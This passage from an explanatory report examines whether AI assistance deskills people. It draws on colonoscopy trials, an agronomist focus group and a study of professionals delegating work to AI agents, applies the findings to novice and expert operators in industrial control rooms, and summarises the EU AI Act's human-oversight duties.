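That is a large drop, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it (the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points). But comparing two periods can't prove that AI caused it, because the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the inexperienced ones between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

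| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, did not differ significantly from the original rate. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

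Each doctor was compared with their own earlier results, but all of them went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. As a group, the inexperienced doctors' adjusted odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 21% lower to 34% higher than at the start.

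The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. The Polish case is more like a plant whose AI is normally on but sometimes fails, and even a temporary loss of skill would do the most harm during such a failure. Doctors using AI also still examine the bowel themselves, while an operator who receives a finished diagnosis may stop practising diagnosis altogether.

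#### What agronomists expect

In *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls* (Porfírio, Santos and Madeira, 2026), four senior agronomists and nine students in Portugal discussed how they would respond to an AI that diagnosed vine diseases. The agronomists shared Bainbridge's concern, fearing that future practitioners would lose the "clinical eye" for disease. Some students said they would tend to accept an explanation rather than check it. The group expected to check every alert in the first year and then to check less.

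None of the 13 participants had used explainable AI in their daily work, so their discussion reflects expectations and can't show whether anyone loses skill. One student made the useful suggestion of checking at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses in the field, as a factory samples its products. A control room could similarly withhold the AI's diagnosis for a random 15% of routine alarms until the operator has entered their own. This would give operators some practice and record how well they diagnose alarms unaided. The rule should exclude alarms that leave little time to act.

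#### Finishing the task or understanding it

Ma and colleagues observed a trade-off between understanding and speed within a single session. Twenty professionals at a technology company, including designers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent. The model was supposed to predict which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left. Participants had to notice this and create a reasonable substitute for that information.

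The seven people who understood their work best completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. Two novices completed all of the required work but could not explain how their model worked. Experts understood more on average (51%, compared with 22% for novices), but three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of those three had given the whole job to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

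Participants chose how to work, so the study can't prove that delegating caused the lack of understanding. It also didn't test anyone later on the same kind of task without AI, and Ma and colleagues describe the findings as a source of hypotheses. Still, an operator with one minute to act on an alarm faces a similar conflict. The display can show the action first and leave the teaching until the reactor is safe, for example by asking the novice at the end of the shift why a faulty transmitter would not have lowered the motor current.

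### When a novice acts and an expert confirms

A crew can also pair a novice, who responds to the alarm, with an expert, who confirms the response. This gives the novice practice and keeps the expert diagnosing faults.

An expert reviewing a colleague's AI-assisted work should see the readings before the AI's explanation. Suppose a novice chooses the wrong action for 20 of 100 alarms. An expert who looks at the readings first and overlooks 10% of these errors would miss two. If the expert instead starts with the same misleading explanation the novice read and overlooks half of the errors, the expert would miss ten.

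The novice should also give a reason, such as "pressure drop high, current low, so I'm starting the standby pump". An expert can correct a wrong reason even when the action is right, but the display cannot correct one that it supplied.

The novice should start the standby pump without waiting for confirmation, but should get confirmation before bypassing an interlock. A plant also has to decide who is responsible. The agronomists said they kept checking because they had to answer to farmers, and a second signature could weaken that pressure if each person assumes the other has checked.

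### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act (2024) requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The Act sets no minimum number of years of experience for overseers and does not distinguish between novices and experts. A plant could assign a novice, but it would have to be able to show that the person was competent. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, so pairing a novice with an expert would be the plant's choice.

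Only some industrial alarms are covered. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, which could apply to a detector at a power station. Chemical production is not on the list, but AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products can also count as high-risk.

These duties were originally due to apply to the listed systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
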